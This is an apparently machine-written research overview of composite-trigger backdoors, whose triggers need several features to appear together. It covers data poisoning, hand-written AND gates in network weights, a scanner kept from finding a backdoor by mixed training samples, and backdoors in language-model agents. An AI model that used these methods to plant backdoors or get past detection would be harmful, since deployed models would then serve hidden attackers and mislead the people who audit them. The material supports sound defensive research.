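# Composite-trigger backdoors: how neural networks learn to respond only when several features appear together

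## What a composite trigger is

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. On ordinary inputs, the network behaves as its owner expects. When an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the network produces an output that an attacker picked in advance. In most research, the trigger is a single thing, such as a small sticker in a photograph or an odd word in a sentence. A composite trigger has several parts, called keys, and the backdoor should act only when all the keys are present.

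A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

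The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training set. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training inputs and changes their labels to the output the attacker wants, called the target label. Training fits the network to both the clean and the poisoned examples, so it learns the attacker's rule along with its ordinary task.

Later work starts from a demonstration by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They used a small network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy, and their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. They trained a separate backdoored network for each of the 90 possible pairs of true digit and attacker's label. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the original network, and on images with the bright pixel the networks missed the attacker's label at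 most 0.09% of the time. For American street signs, they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Researchers measure such an attack by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Held-out images contain no triggers, so a customer who tests a delivered model on them measures only clean accuracy. A backdoored model can therefore pass an ordinary acceptance test.

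### The truth table

With two keys, A and B, there are four kinds of input, and the attacker wants the target label on only one of them.

| Key A | Key B | Output the attacker wants | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | the correct one | clean accuracy |
| present | absent | the correct one | false triggered rate |
| absent | present | the correct one | false triggered rate |
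| present | present | the target label | attack success rate |

A composite trigger is the logical AND of its keys. With two keys, an input that has both contains the full trigger, and an input that has only one contains a partial trigger. A key does not have to be visible. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for language models in which one key is conventional trigger text and the other is the length of the input.

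A trigger with *n* keys has 2ⁿ possible combinations, and all but two of them (no keys and all keys) are partial triggers. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that uses three keys: a shift in the robot's starting pose, a pattern in the camera image and a suffix on the written instruction. The training recipe pairs each of the six partial combinations with the robot's normal action.

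The middle rows got a measure of their own from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. For a partial trigger S, the false triggered rate is

FTR(S) is the fraction of inputs outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label when S is added to them.

The count must exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because their correct label is also the one the attacker wants.

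Yang and colleagues trained a film-review classifier with a long trigger sentence about having watched the movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence produced the target label 96% of the time. Shorter versions that kept only the friends, only last weekend or only the nearby cinema did so 94%, 93% and 40% of the time. Adding the same sentences to reviews given to a clean model produced that label in 6 to 7% of cases through ordinary mistakes, so a rate of a few per cent is not a sign of a backdoor. The 96% success rate alone cannot distinguish this model from a true AND, which would respond only when all three details appeared together. Yang and colleagues average the rate over the partial triggers, which gives about 76% for these three sentences and hides the gap between 94% and 40%. It is more informative to report the rate for each kind of partial trigger separately,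 as Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* for keys placed in different parts of a prompt.

### Other backdoors with similar names

The terminology is inconsistent. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-trigger" for backdoors that need every trigger at once. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it mainly for a model with many triggers that each work alone. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses it for both. *LoRAScan* (2026) has the clearest usage, in which "multi-trigger" means that any one trigger is enough and "composite" means that all of them are necessary. Older image papers call the composite case "N-to-One".

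Independent triggers act as a logical OR, so both middle rows of the table change to "target label". Li and colleagues poisoned one image dataset with ten different triggers, adding each to a separate 1% of the images and using the same target label for all of them. The triggers worked alongside one another, with an average success rate of 98.5%. The false triggered rate doesn't apply to such a model, because any one trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

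Stacking several patterns on one image does not by itself create a composite trigger, which activates the backdoor only when all its parts are present. Li and colleagues also tried stacking, blending four patterns into each poisoned image. The full stack activated the backdoor at least 90% of the time, but one component, a colour filter, still activated it 53% of the time by itself, and another, a slight warping of the image, did so 21% of the time. Earlier in training, these two figures had been as high as 97% and 46%. The training set contained no correctly labelled images with just one of the patterns, so the network was not trained to ignore a pattern that appeared alone.

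The trigger in *A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is composite, but only just. Like a stack, it combines several patterns, in this case a faint warp, faint noise and a sharpening filter. The researchers noticed that a network could come to rely on one pattern and ignore the others, so they added training images that carried a single pattern and kept the correct label. The full combination then succeeded almost 100% of the time on three datasets, while single patterns still succeeded about 20 to 40% of the time. Vu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the backdoor needs all the patterns together, but the single-pattern rates are too high for that. The attack is better described as a composite trigger with a lot of leakage, which is the term for activation by a partial trigger. The added images also didn't cover the three possible pairs of patterns, which are partial triggers too.

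Some backdoors work only on inputs of one class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, call these source-class-specific, and give the example of sunglasses that make a model classify a chosen group of people, and nobody else, as "administrator". The stop-sign attack in *BadNets* also has this form, since the attackers relabelled only stop signs. Logically this is a conjunction of trigger and class, but in practice it differs from a composite trigger because the class is what the model predicts, and an attacker cannot simply add it to an input. The attacker also doesn't have to make examples for one of the middle rows, since a stop sign without a sticker is ordinary training data. The attack that Ma and colleagues propose instead needs a trigger plus some innocuous feature that any class can share, such as a smile or rainy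 weather. They present it as a new type of backdoor, but by the truth table it is a composite trigger with the smile as a key.

### Familiar keys and inserted keys

Some keys are things the model can already recognise. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, made a face-recognition model name a third person whenever two particular people appeared in one picture. They started from the observation that when an image contains objects of several classes, all of those classes have large logits, even though the model reports only one. The model therefore already has detectors for both keys, and the attacker's training mainly has to teach it to name the third person when both are present.

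Other keys are artificial patterns that the attacker adds to the input. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses one pattern in each of the red, green and blue channels of an image. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on two datasets when all three patterns were present, and the backdoor is designed not to activate if any of them is missing. With artificial keys, the network has to learn to detect each key as well as to combine them.

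Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put their bright pixel was dark in every ordinary image, so users would not set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker can't rule out accidents this way when the trigger is a familiar object or a common word, because these often appear in other people's inputs.

### Why an attacker would want a conjunction

An attacker needs a trigger that rarely appears by accident, because accidental activations expose the backdoor. The simplest choice is a rare word, but rare words are conspicuous in text. Yang and colleagues inserted the meaningless string "cf" into film reviews, deleted the words of each review one at a time, and measured the perplexity of the remaining text (roughly, how poorly a language model predicts it). Deleting "cf" always ranked among the 10% of deletions that lowered perplexity most, so a simple filter could find it. An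 attacker can instead look for a word that is rare but less conspicuous. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses "dormant", which is uncommon in chat data but natural in discussions of volcanoes or bank accounts.

A combination of keys can be rare even when each key is ordinary. Suppose two keys each appear by chance in 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Then both appear in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs, or 0.01%. In a million inputs, a single-key backdoor would activate by accident about 10,000 times, and a two-key backdoor about 100 times.

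That hundredfold gain requires the features to be independent, and things that appear in the same photograph rarely are. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). One of the triggers that Lin and colleagues used was a person holding an umbrella overhead. Suppose people appear in 30% of a photo collection and umbrellas in 1%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.3% of photos. But umbrellas usually appear with someone holding them. If 80% of umbrella photos include a person, the pair appears in 0.8% of photos, so the combination is only slightly rarer than an umbrella alone. Requiring the person to hold the umbrella overhead makes the condition somewhat rarer. Even a weak correlation can make a combination much more common. For two features that each appear in 1% of photos, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of both appearing from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

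The calculation also assumes that partial triggers never set off the backdoor. With two independent keys at 1%, 1.98% of inputs contain exactly one key, which is 198 times as many as contain both. If just 5% of those partial triggers set off the backdoor, they cause about ten times as many accidental activations as inputs that contain both keys by chance. Even a rate of 0.5% is enough to double the total number of accidents. So a false triggered rate that looks small in a results table can still account for most accidental activations in use, at least when the keys are common.

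*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports how often triggers fire by accident. It describes backdoored language-model agents with triggers of one to five words, tested on 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration. One-word triggers produced false activations on 0.8 to 1.2% of queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3%. With four or five words the rate levelled off at 0.1%. Adding the second word cut the rate by a factor of three or four. If the one-word rate reflects how often a trigger word appears by chance, and the words appear independently, the reduction should be closer to a factor of 100. That would put the two-word rate at about 0.01%, or half a query in 5,000, which is too low to measure accurately with this sample. But the observed rate of at least 0.2% is ten or more queries, well above that prediction. The difference could come from words that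 tend to occur together, from leakage, or from both, and the published rates are not enough to tell which.

Composite triggers appeal to attackers partly because they are less likely to be set off by accident. They are also harder for several detection tools to find, because those tools search a model for one small, powerful trigger rather than a combination of familiar features.

### Who controls the data and the training

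Studies differ in how much power they give the attacker. In *BadNets*, the attacker is a company or individual whom the user has hired to train the network. This trainer may change the data, the training settings or the finished weights, and the user checks only accuracy. Huang and colleagues likewise assume a provider with full control of data and training. Wen and colleagues instead distinguish a data provider, a model owner who does the training, and the end users. Their attacker is the data provider, who can slip in a small number of examples but cannot change the training procedure or the weights.

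Whether the attacker controls training or only supplies data matters more for a composite trigger than for a sticker. An attacker who runs the training can measure the false triggered rate and retrain until it is low, but one who supplies only data has to include the right partial-trigger examples in advance and hope that the owner's training run teaches the model to respond only when all the features appear together. A low false triggered rate in the first setting is therefore weak evidence that it will be low in the second.

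A user may also set off the backdoor without meaning to. Wen and colleagues consider one case in which a user works with the attacker and submits triggered inputs on purpose, and another in which an ordinary conversation grows until it passes the length threshold. The victim may also be a later owner of the model. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American street-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as someone might after downloading it. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the original trigger.

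## How network weights can compute an AND

An attacker with access to a network's weights can write a backdoor into them by hand, without poisoning data or training the network. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) demonstrates this, starting from single neurons that compute NOT, AND and OR. The AND neuron is the simplest example of a gate, the computation that passes the backdoor signal on only when every key is present.

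Suppose the network already has a detector for each of two keys. The output of the first detector, x₁, is 1 when key A is present and 0 when it is absent, and x₂ does the same for key B. The gate is one more neuron, with positive weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b:

output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

### Choosing the bias

The output should be zero when only one key is present, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be zero or less. That means b can be at most −max(w₁, w₂). An input with no keys then gives zero too, because its sum is just b. The output should be positive when both keys are present, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be more than zero. Together these conditions give

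−(w₁ + w₂) < b ≤ −max(w₁, w₂).

The distance between the two limits equals the smaller weight. For example, with weights of 5 and 0.2, the bias must fall between −5.2 and −5, and even the full trigger cannot produce an output above 0.2. The gate has more room for error when its keys have similar weights.

Hong and colleagues give the bias for AND as roughly −max(w₁, w₂) + ε, where ε is a small number. If ε is positive, this bias is slightly too high, and the key with the larger weight produces an output of ε on its own. Their bias for OR, −min(w₁, w₂) − ε, is slightly too low, so the key with the smaller weight produces nothing on its own. Reversing the sign of ε fixes both formulas. A leak of size ε does little harm if later layers filter out small values, but a backdoor usually multiplies the gate's output by a large weight, which amplifies the leak.

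With both weights equal to 1, the bias can be anything above −2 and up to −1. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use −1, which makes the output exactly 0 or 1 but leaves no room for a detector that reads slightly too high. A bias of −1.5 is in the middle of the range:

| Key A (x₁) | Key B (x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
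| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gate still has to change the network's answer. If its output feeds the target label's logit with a weight of 20, the full trigger adds 10 to that logit, and the network picks the target label whenever the correct class led it by less than 10. On the other three rows, the gate adds nothing.

### When one key is too strong

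Real detectors output a range of values, not just 0 and 1. A face that fills the photograph may produce a much larger activation than a face in the background. If key A gives x₁ = 1.8 and key B is absent, the sum is 1.8 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the gate still opens. With the weight of 20, this adds 6 to the target logit, compared with 10 for the full trigger. Whether this changes the answer depends on how far the correct class's logit was above the target's.

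The bias alone can't prevent this. A bias of −1.9 would block the strong key, but the full trigger would then produce only 0.1, and a slightly weak detector would stop it from working. A better repair is to cap each detector at 1 before adding them up. Two ReLU neurons can do that:

cap(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

For x = 1.8 this gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the gate's sum returns to −0.5 and the output is zero. This step requires an extra layer with two neurons per key.

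A cap doesn't help when a detector responds weakly to a lookalike of its key. If key A gives 1 and a lookalike of key B gives 0.6, the sum including the bias is 0.1, so the gate gives a small output when it should give none. A steeper function, 5·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.8), maps values of 0.6 or less to 0 and values of 0.8 or more to 1. Hänni and colleagues put a layer with this kind of rounding between successive AND layers, because small errors would otherwise grow with depth. They cite weak evidence that real networks do something similar: in the small language model GPT-2, small changes to the internal activations hardly change the output.

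### Backdoors written by hand

Hong and colleagues had to build their gates into networks that were already trained. They looked for neurons they could remove without reducing accuracy, and strengthened the weights into them until the neurons' activations on clean and triggered images hardly overlapped. Then they set the biases and connected the neurons to the target logit. Across four image datasets, the handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. On one dataset, 50 sample images were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result.

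They also had to choose a bias that allowed for activations varying from image to image. If a neuron's activations on clean images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they set the bias to −μ − kσ, with k between about 1 and 3. For a normal distribution, k = 1 leaves 16% of clean images above the threshold and k = 3 leaves 0.1%. This bias was mainly meant to protect the backdoor from later training on clean data. A neuron that outputs zero on clean images passes back no training signal, so that training doesn't change the weights before it.

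Their triggers in these experiments were single patterns, such as a square in the corner of the image. The results show that weights set by hand can carry a working backdoor, but not how well a handcrafted AND stays inactive when only part of the trigger is present. To build such an AND, the attacker would also need to measure activations on partial triggers and set the threshold above them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) moved the gate out of the network and into malicious hardware that monitors a few neurons and alters the logits.

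### More than two keys

With n keys of weight 1, the full trigger gives a sum of n and the closest partial trigger gives n − 1, so the bias must satisfy −n < b ≤ −(n − 1). This range is always one unit wide, which is half of the full trigger's sum for two keys, a third for three and a tenth for ten.

Suppose each detector can be off by a fraction δ in either direction when its key is present. The largest sum from a partial trigger is then (n − 1)(1 + δ), and the smallest sum from a full trigger is n(1 − δ). A bias can separate them only if δ is below 1/(2n − 1), which is 33% for two keys, 20% for three and about 5% for ten. Capping the detectors at 1 removes the overshoot and raises the limit to 1/n, which is still only 10% for ten keys.

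Inputs missing only one key are the hardest to reject because they come closest to the threshold. If the gate activates when it shouldn't, it should do so most on those inputs. A deeper network can avoid the shrinking margin by combining keys two at a time. Eight keys then take three layers of two-key gates, and each gate has the same margin as in the two-key case, provided the network rescales the outputs to 1 between layers.

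### Other ways to build a conjunction

A negative weight can do the work of the threshold. For detectors that are never negative, the expression

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. When both keys are present at strength 1, it gives 1. When key A has strength 1.8 and key B is absent, it gives 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, so a strong key cannot open this gate alone. The second neuron detects A without B and cancels the signal. Negative weights also allow a trigger that requires something to be missing. In the worked example of Hong and colleagues, the backdoor acts when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent, and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is enough to compute that.

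A network can also compute an AND by multiplying. Many recent language models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, pass one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU, and multiply the results. If one sum measures key A and the other measures key B, the product is large only when both sums are large. If the measurement for an absent key is exactly zero, the product is zero however strong the other key is. If it is 0.2 instead, and the other key has a strength of 1.8, the product is 0.36, about a third of the full response. The additive gate does worse on the same input, giving 1.8 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as for the full trigger.

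Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. An attention layer scores each pair of positions by multiplying a vector from one by a vector from the other, and copies information mainly from the highest-scoring positions. (One of these vectors is called a key, which is unrelated to the keys of a trigger.) The score can depend on both tokens, so information about an earlier trigger word can reach the position of a later one only when both words are in the prompt.

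*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) gives a precise version of this for the task of deciding, for each number in a list, whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of M. A single attention unit with three-dimensional embeddings can do this for the whole list. The embeddings make the attention score a sum of cosines that peaks at a match, and a blank token receives the attention when there is no match. Standard transformers cannot represent the three-number version efficiently. In a test of that version, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that ordinary attention performed worse than methods that compare three tokens at a time. A three-key backdoor largely avoids this difficulty because its keys are fixed, so the network can detect each one separately and add up the results instead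 of searching every possible triple.

When one attention unit learns two conjunctions that share a part, they can interfere with each other. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this in very small transformers, where the attention pattern and the copied information are computed separately. A unit that learns to predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" will also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". This happens because the word before the blank affects how much the unit attends to "keep", but what the unit copies depends on "keep" alone.

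A classifier can also behave like an AND without any gate neuron, because it outputs the label with the largest logit. Suppose the correct class leads the target label by 6, and each key adds 4 to the target logit. With one key, the correct class still leads by 2, but with both keys, the target leads by 2. This AND is unreliable because the correct class's initial lead varies between inputs. If the lead is only 3, one key is enough, and if it is 9, even both keys fail. A single key should therefore trigger the backdoor most often on ambiguous inputs, where the correct class has only a small lead.

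The difference matters more for a language model that samples its output according to the logits. With only two possible outputs and the same lead of 6, the target has a probability of about 0.25% with no keys, 12% with one key and 88% with both. A test that records only the most likely output would show no response to a partial trigger, even though one key makes the target almost 50 times as likely.

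### Many gates in shared neurons

A gate can share its neurons with other computations. Networks appear to represent far more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a key) than they have neurons. They can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works only if few features are active at once, because each active feature adds noise when the network reads the others. Theorists have worked out how many ANDs a layer can compute under these conditions, and their results also predict when a gate will misfire.

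The straightforward method uses one neuron for each pair of features, so 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer in principle by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether A and B are both present, they average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both. If A is present but B is not, a neuron in this group outputs zero unless its subset includes another active feature.

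That third feature causes the interference. The average never falls below the correct value, so every error pushes towards false activation. Suppose the input has m possible features, of which at most s are active, and the layer has d neurons. When only one of the two features is present, the bound on the error is of order s²·log²m/√d. When neither is present, it is of order s³·log⁴m/d, which shrinks much faster as the layer gets wider. A backdoor that used a wide layer of this kind would falsely activate mainly on partial triggers.

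For an allowed error of ε, the number of neurons grows only as (log m)⁸/ε². When the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of m. These growth rates are a poor guide to the number of neurons needed in networks of ordinary size. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that the logarithmic term alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, about twenty times as many, but an allowed error of 0.1 multiplies the logarithmic term by 100, which more than cancels the saving.

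Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit for a more demanding task, in which one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of pairwise ANDs, depending on its parameters. Specifying a list of m′ ANDs takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs. Their construction comes close to this limit for inputs with at most two active features. Hänni and colleagues' network can use fewer neurons because, as Shi and colleagues explain, it computes one fixed collection of ANDs and doesn't have to encode a choice among lists.

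This limit doesn't prevent a composite backdoor, which adds only one AND to everything else the network computes. Interference is more likely to be a problem, and *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for calculating it. The model stores each feature as a random direction in a vector with d entries. With k features active, reading one feature gives about 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't, plus noise of about √(k/d). An AND gate adds two readings and compares the total with a threshold, such as 1.5.

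In a vector with 1,000 entries and 50 active features, the noise in the sum of two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If neither of the two features being read is active, the noise must reach 1.5 to open the gate, which happens about once in a million inputs. If one is active, the noise only has to reach 0.5, which happens on about 6% of inputs. That rate drops to roughly 0.03% when the vector has only 10 active features. A gate that seems reliable on short, simple inputs could therefore open by mistake on inputs with many active features.

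The best threshold in this model is somewhat above 1.5. Inactive features greatly outnumber active ones, so they have more chances to produce an unusually high reading, and the gate needs more protection against false activation than against a missed trigger. In simulations with 1,024 active features, the raised threshold made every pairwise gate correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while the midpoint threshold did so in 2 trials at the same width. These results assume that the active features are chosen at random. If an adversary can choose them to interfere with a gate, the width that guarantees correct answers grows with k² instead of k.

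### What training finds

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. The evidence about training comes from small networks on artificial tasks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to answer "true" if both inputs in any of eight pairs were active. The network had enough neurons to give each pair its own, but it learned to use overlapping groups. One pair used six neurons, and one neuron responded to four pairs.

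In that network, training produced both the threshold and the inhibition described above. The neurons that count as evidence for "true" have clearly negative biases, like the AND neuron of Hong and colleagues. Two inputs from different pairs can still activate a few of these neurons and produce a partial signal, which other neurons cancel through negative weights to the output. These inhibitory neurons give opposite signs to the two inputs of a genuine pair, so they stay inactive for a true match and respond when an input appears without its partner.

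Adler and colleagues also tested conjunctions of four inputs. Half of the training examples satisfied a conjunction, and the rest had only three of its four inputs active. In layers of 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, errors began when there were as many conjunctions as neurons. In theory, the number of pairwise ANDs a layer can compute grows almost as fast as the square of its number of neurons. The tasks differ, but training seems to use much less than the available capacity.

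In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, with three active at a time. The training loss gave equal total weight to pairs with neither, one or both inputs active. Unlike in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, positive for some and negative for others, and contributed to every AND. The output for a pair adds the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Unrelated inputs still add noise, and Newgas estimates that its variance grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

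Training may not need to create the conjunction. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A backdoor could then form in the later weights alone, by learning which existing neurons to combine. Finding a readable "A and B" signal inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

When Newgas made ten or more of the 100 inputs active at once, training began to produce worse solutions, especially in narrow layers. One of these solutions added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. Its output is 0.8 when both inputs are present and 0.4 when only one is, so a partial match gets half the full response.

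## Image classifiers triggered by two familiar objects

When a picture contains two familiar objects, the network already gives both of their classes large logits. The composite attack of Lin and colleagues therefore only has to teach the network to raise the logit of a third class, the target label, above those two.

The most detailed experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The two trigger objects were an airplane and a car, and the target label was "bird". In this scenario, the attacker runs the training and has the full training set.

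### Three kinds of training data

A CIFAR-10 image contains one object that nearly fills the frame, so the attacker has to make pictures that contain two. Lin and colleagues made these with a program they call a mixer, which cut two images in half and joined one half of each. For face photographs, which are larger, the mixer cut out one face and pasted it into the background of another photograph. For news stories, it replaced the second half of one story with the second half of another.

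The CIFAR-10 training set then had three parts:

| Kind of sample | Content | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | an unchanged image | its own class | 25,000 |
| Mixed | halves of two images from the same class | that class | 25,000 |
| Poisoned | half an airplane image and half a car image | bird | 5,000 |

The mixer made new combinations for every pass through the data, and this variety seems to have been necessary. Lin and colleagues had earlier tried to work without the original training set, generating artificial airplane and car images by optimising inputs to the network. The backdoors worked poorly and accuracy on normal images fell. They attribute this to the optimisation, which produced nearly the same few combinations each time.

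The mixed samples keep the network from using the join between the two halves of an image as the trigger. Without them, the only spliced images in the training set are the poisoned ones, so a sharp vertical line down the picture perfectly predicts "bird". A line is also much easier to detect than an airplane together with a car. When Lin and colleagues left out the mixed samples, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, but a scanner that reconstructs triggers recovered a straight vertical line from the network. With mixed samples, the line appears in all ten classes, so it doesn't predict any of them. The attack success rate dropped to 80.8%, but the scanner found nothing suspicious.

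So the network with the higher success rate had learned the wrong trigger. This could not be seen from the success rate, because the test images came from the same mixer and had the same line. Testing on partial triggers, or on spliced images with no keys, would probably have exposed the problem, because a network that responds to the line should also classify two spliced halves of different cats as "bird".

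Mixed samples can't replace the normal ones either. A network trained on only mixed and poisoned samples had a similar success rate (79.9%), but its clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.7%. The scanner also detected it, through a trigger resembling an image filter.

The mixed samples can also teach the network rules the attacker didn't intend. In this training set, two halves from the same class always keep their ordinary label, and two halves from different classes are always labeled "bird". The rule "if the halves don't match, answer bird" therefore fits the data as well as the intended rule does. So does "if there is an airplane beside anything else, answer bird". Negative samples, such as half an airplane joined to half a ship and labeled "airplane", could rule these out, but Lin and colleagues didn't include any in their training procedure.

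A later test of a possible defence gives some indirect evidence on this. They joined randomly chosen images and recorded the network's answers. When one half was an airplane, the most common answer was "airplane", which counts against the rule about mismatched halves. The second most common was "bird", which could be a sign of leakage but could also occur without it. If the other half comes from each class equally often, it is a car 10% of the time, and at a success rate of 80.8% those images alone make "bird" the answer about 8% of the time. Images that are half bird add a few per cent more. A class with no part in the attack, such as "ship", would get only about 5% if the network chose each half of an airplane-ship image equally often.

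### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on six other tasks. In face recognition, the keys were two particular people and the target was a third. In news classification, the network labeled a story that combined world news with sports as "business". The other four tasks were traffic sign recognition and object detection on three collections of photographs. In object detection, the network must draw a box around each object and name it.

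| Task | Score of the clean model | Score of the backdoored model | Attack success, keys only | Attack success, keys added to another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Object detection, COCO | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | – |
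| Object detection, VOC | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | – |
| Object detection, ILSVRC | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | – |

The object detection scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. So a score of 0.721 doesn't mean that 72.1% of triggered photographs fooled the detector. Lin and colleagues nevertheless average all seven numbers to get an overall attack success rate of 76.5%. The four classification tasks alone average 85.5%.

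The last column covers a harder case, in which the two keys appear alongside something else that the network would normally identify. For faces, the two key people appear in the background of a third person's portrait. The success rate falls by about five percentage points, because the third face raises the logit for that person's label, which the target label's logit must also exceed.

The face network distinguished 1,283 people, and 467 poisoned samples, or 0.08% of the training set, were enough to backdoor it. The news network had only four topics and needed about 9%.

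Most of the classification tests used images or text that the mixer had assembled, so Lin and colleagues also made some by hand. They combined faces in Photoshop, and the attack worked on 8 of 9 pictures that showed only the two key people and on 7 of 9 that also included a third person. They also wrote a few news passages that switched from one topic to the other with a phrase such as "by the way", and these also activated the backdoor. The samples are small, but they suggest that the networks were not relying on traces left by the mixer.

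### Objects in a particular arrangement

Photographs for object detection usually contain several objects, so the attacker can often find the trigger in the existing data. In COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, Lin and colleagues looked for people holding an umbrella overhead and trained the detector to report a traffic light. They defined "overhead" through the boxes around the two objects:

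- The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person.
- The centre of the person is between the left and right edges of the umbrella.
- The two boxes overlap by more than a small minimum.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's box, so that both are at a similar distance from the camera.

The detector scored 0.769 on photographs that met these conditions, and 0.727 when Lin and colleagues trained it with pasted images instead of natural ones. Among other combinations, a person walking a dog was misidentified as a stop sign with a score of 0.75, a cake with a knife as a bowl with 0.645, and a keyboard with a mouse as a toaster with 0.521. The lowest scores came from the ILSVRC collection, which has many missing or incorrect labels.

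The objects must also be arranged in a particular way to trigger this backdoor. An umbrella and a person side by side are only a partial trigger. Lin and colleagues show an example of such a picture on which the detector behaves normally, but they don't say how often it does.

### How much of the network has to change

If the detectors for both keys exist before the attack, retraining the last few layers of a clean network should be enough to add the backdoor. Lin and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with seven trainable layers:

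| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| last 1 | 80.9% | 22.5% |
| last 3 | 82.7% | 62.8% |
| last 5 | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| all 7, from scratch | 82.4% | 80.8% |

Retraining only the last layer produced a weak backdoor because that layer can only add up existing features with new weights. Retraining three layers allowed new combinations of those features and reached more than three quarters of the full success rate. The earlier layers still matter, perhaps because they had never processed half an airplane next to half a car. The face network gives stronger evidence that the final layers can build a backdoor from existing features. Its attackers retrained only the final three layers and left the previous 13 unchanged, and the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time. The mixer pastes whole faces, so the existing detectors could process both trigger faces in full.

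Lin and colleagues also tried triggers made of three and four people. The success rate fell only slightly, from 86.3% with two people to 85.0% with three and 83.6% with four. These figures don't show that the network needed to see everyone in the trigger. Four people can form 14 partial triggers, and a network that answered with the target's name for any two of the four would have scored just as well. Training didn't discourage this, since it used pictures of one person and pictures of all the key people but none with a number in between.

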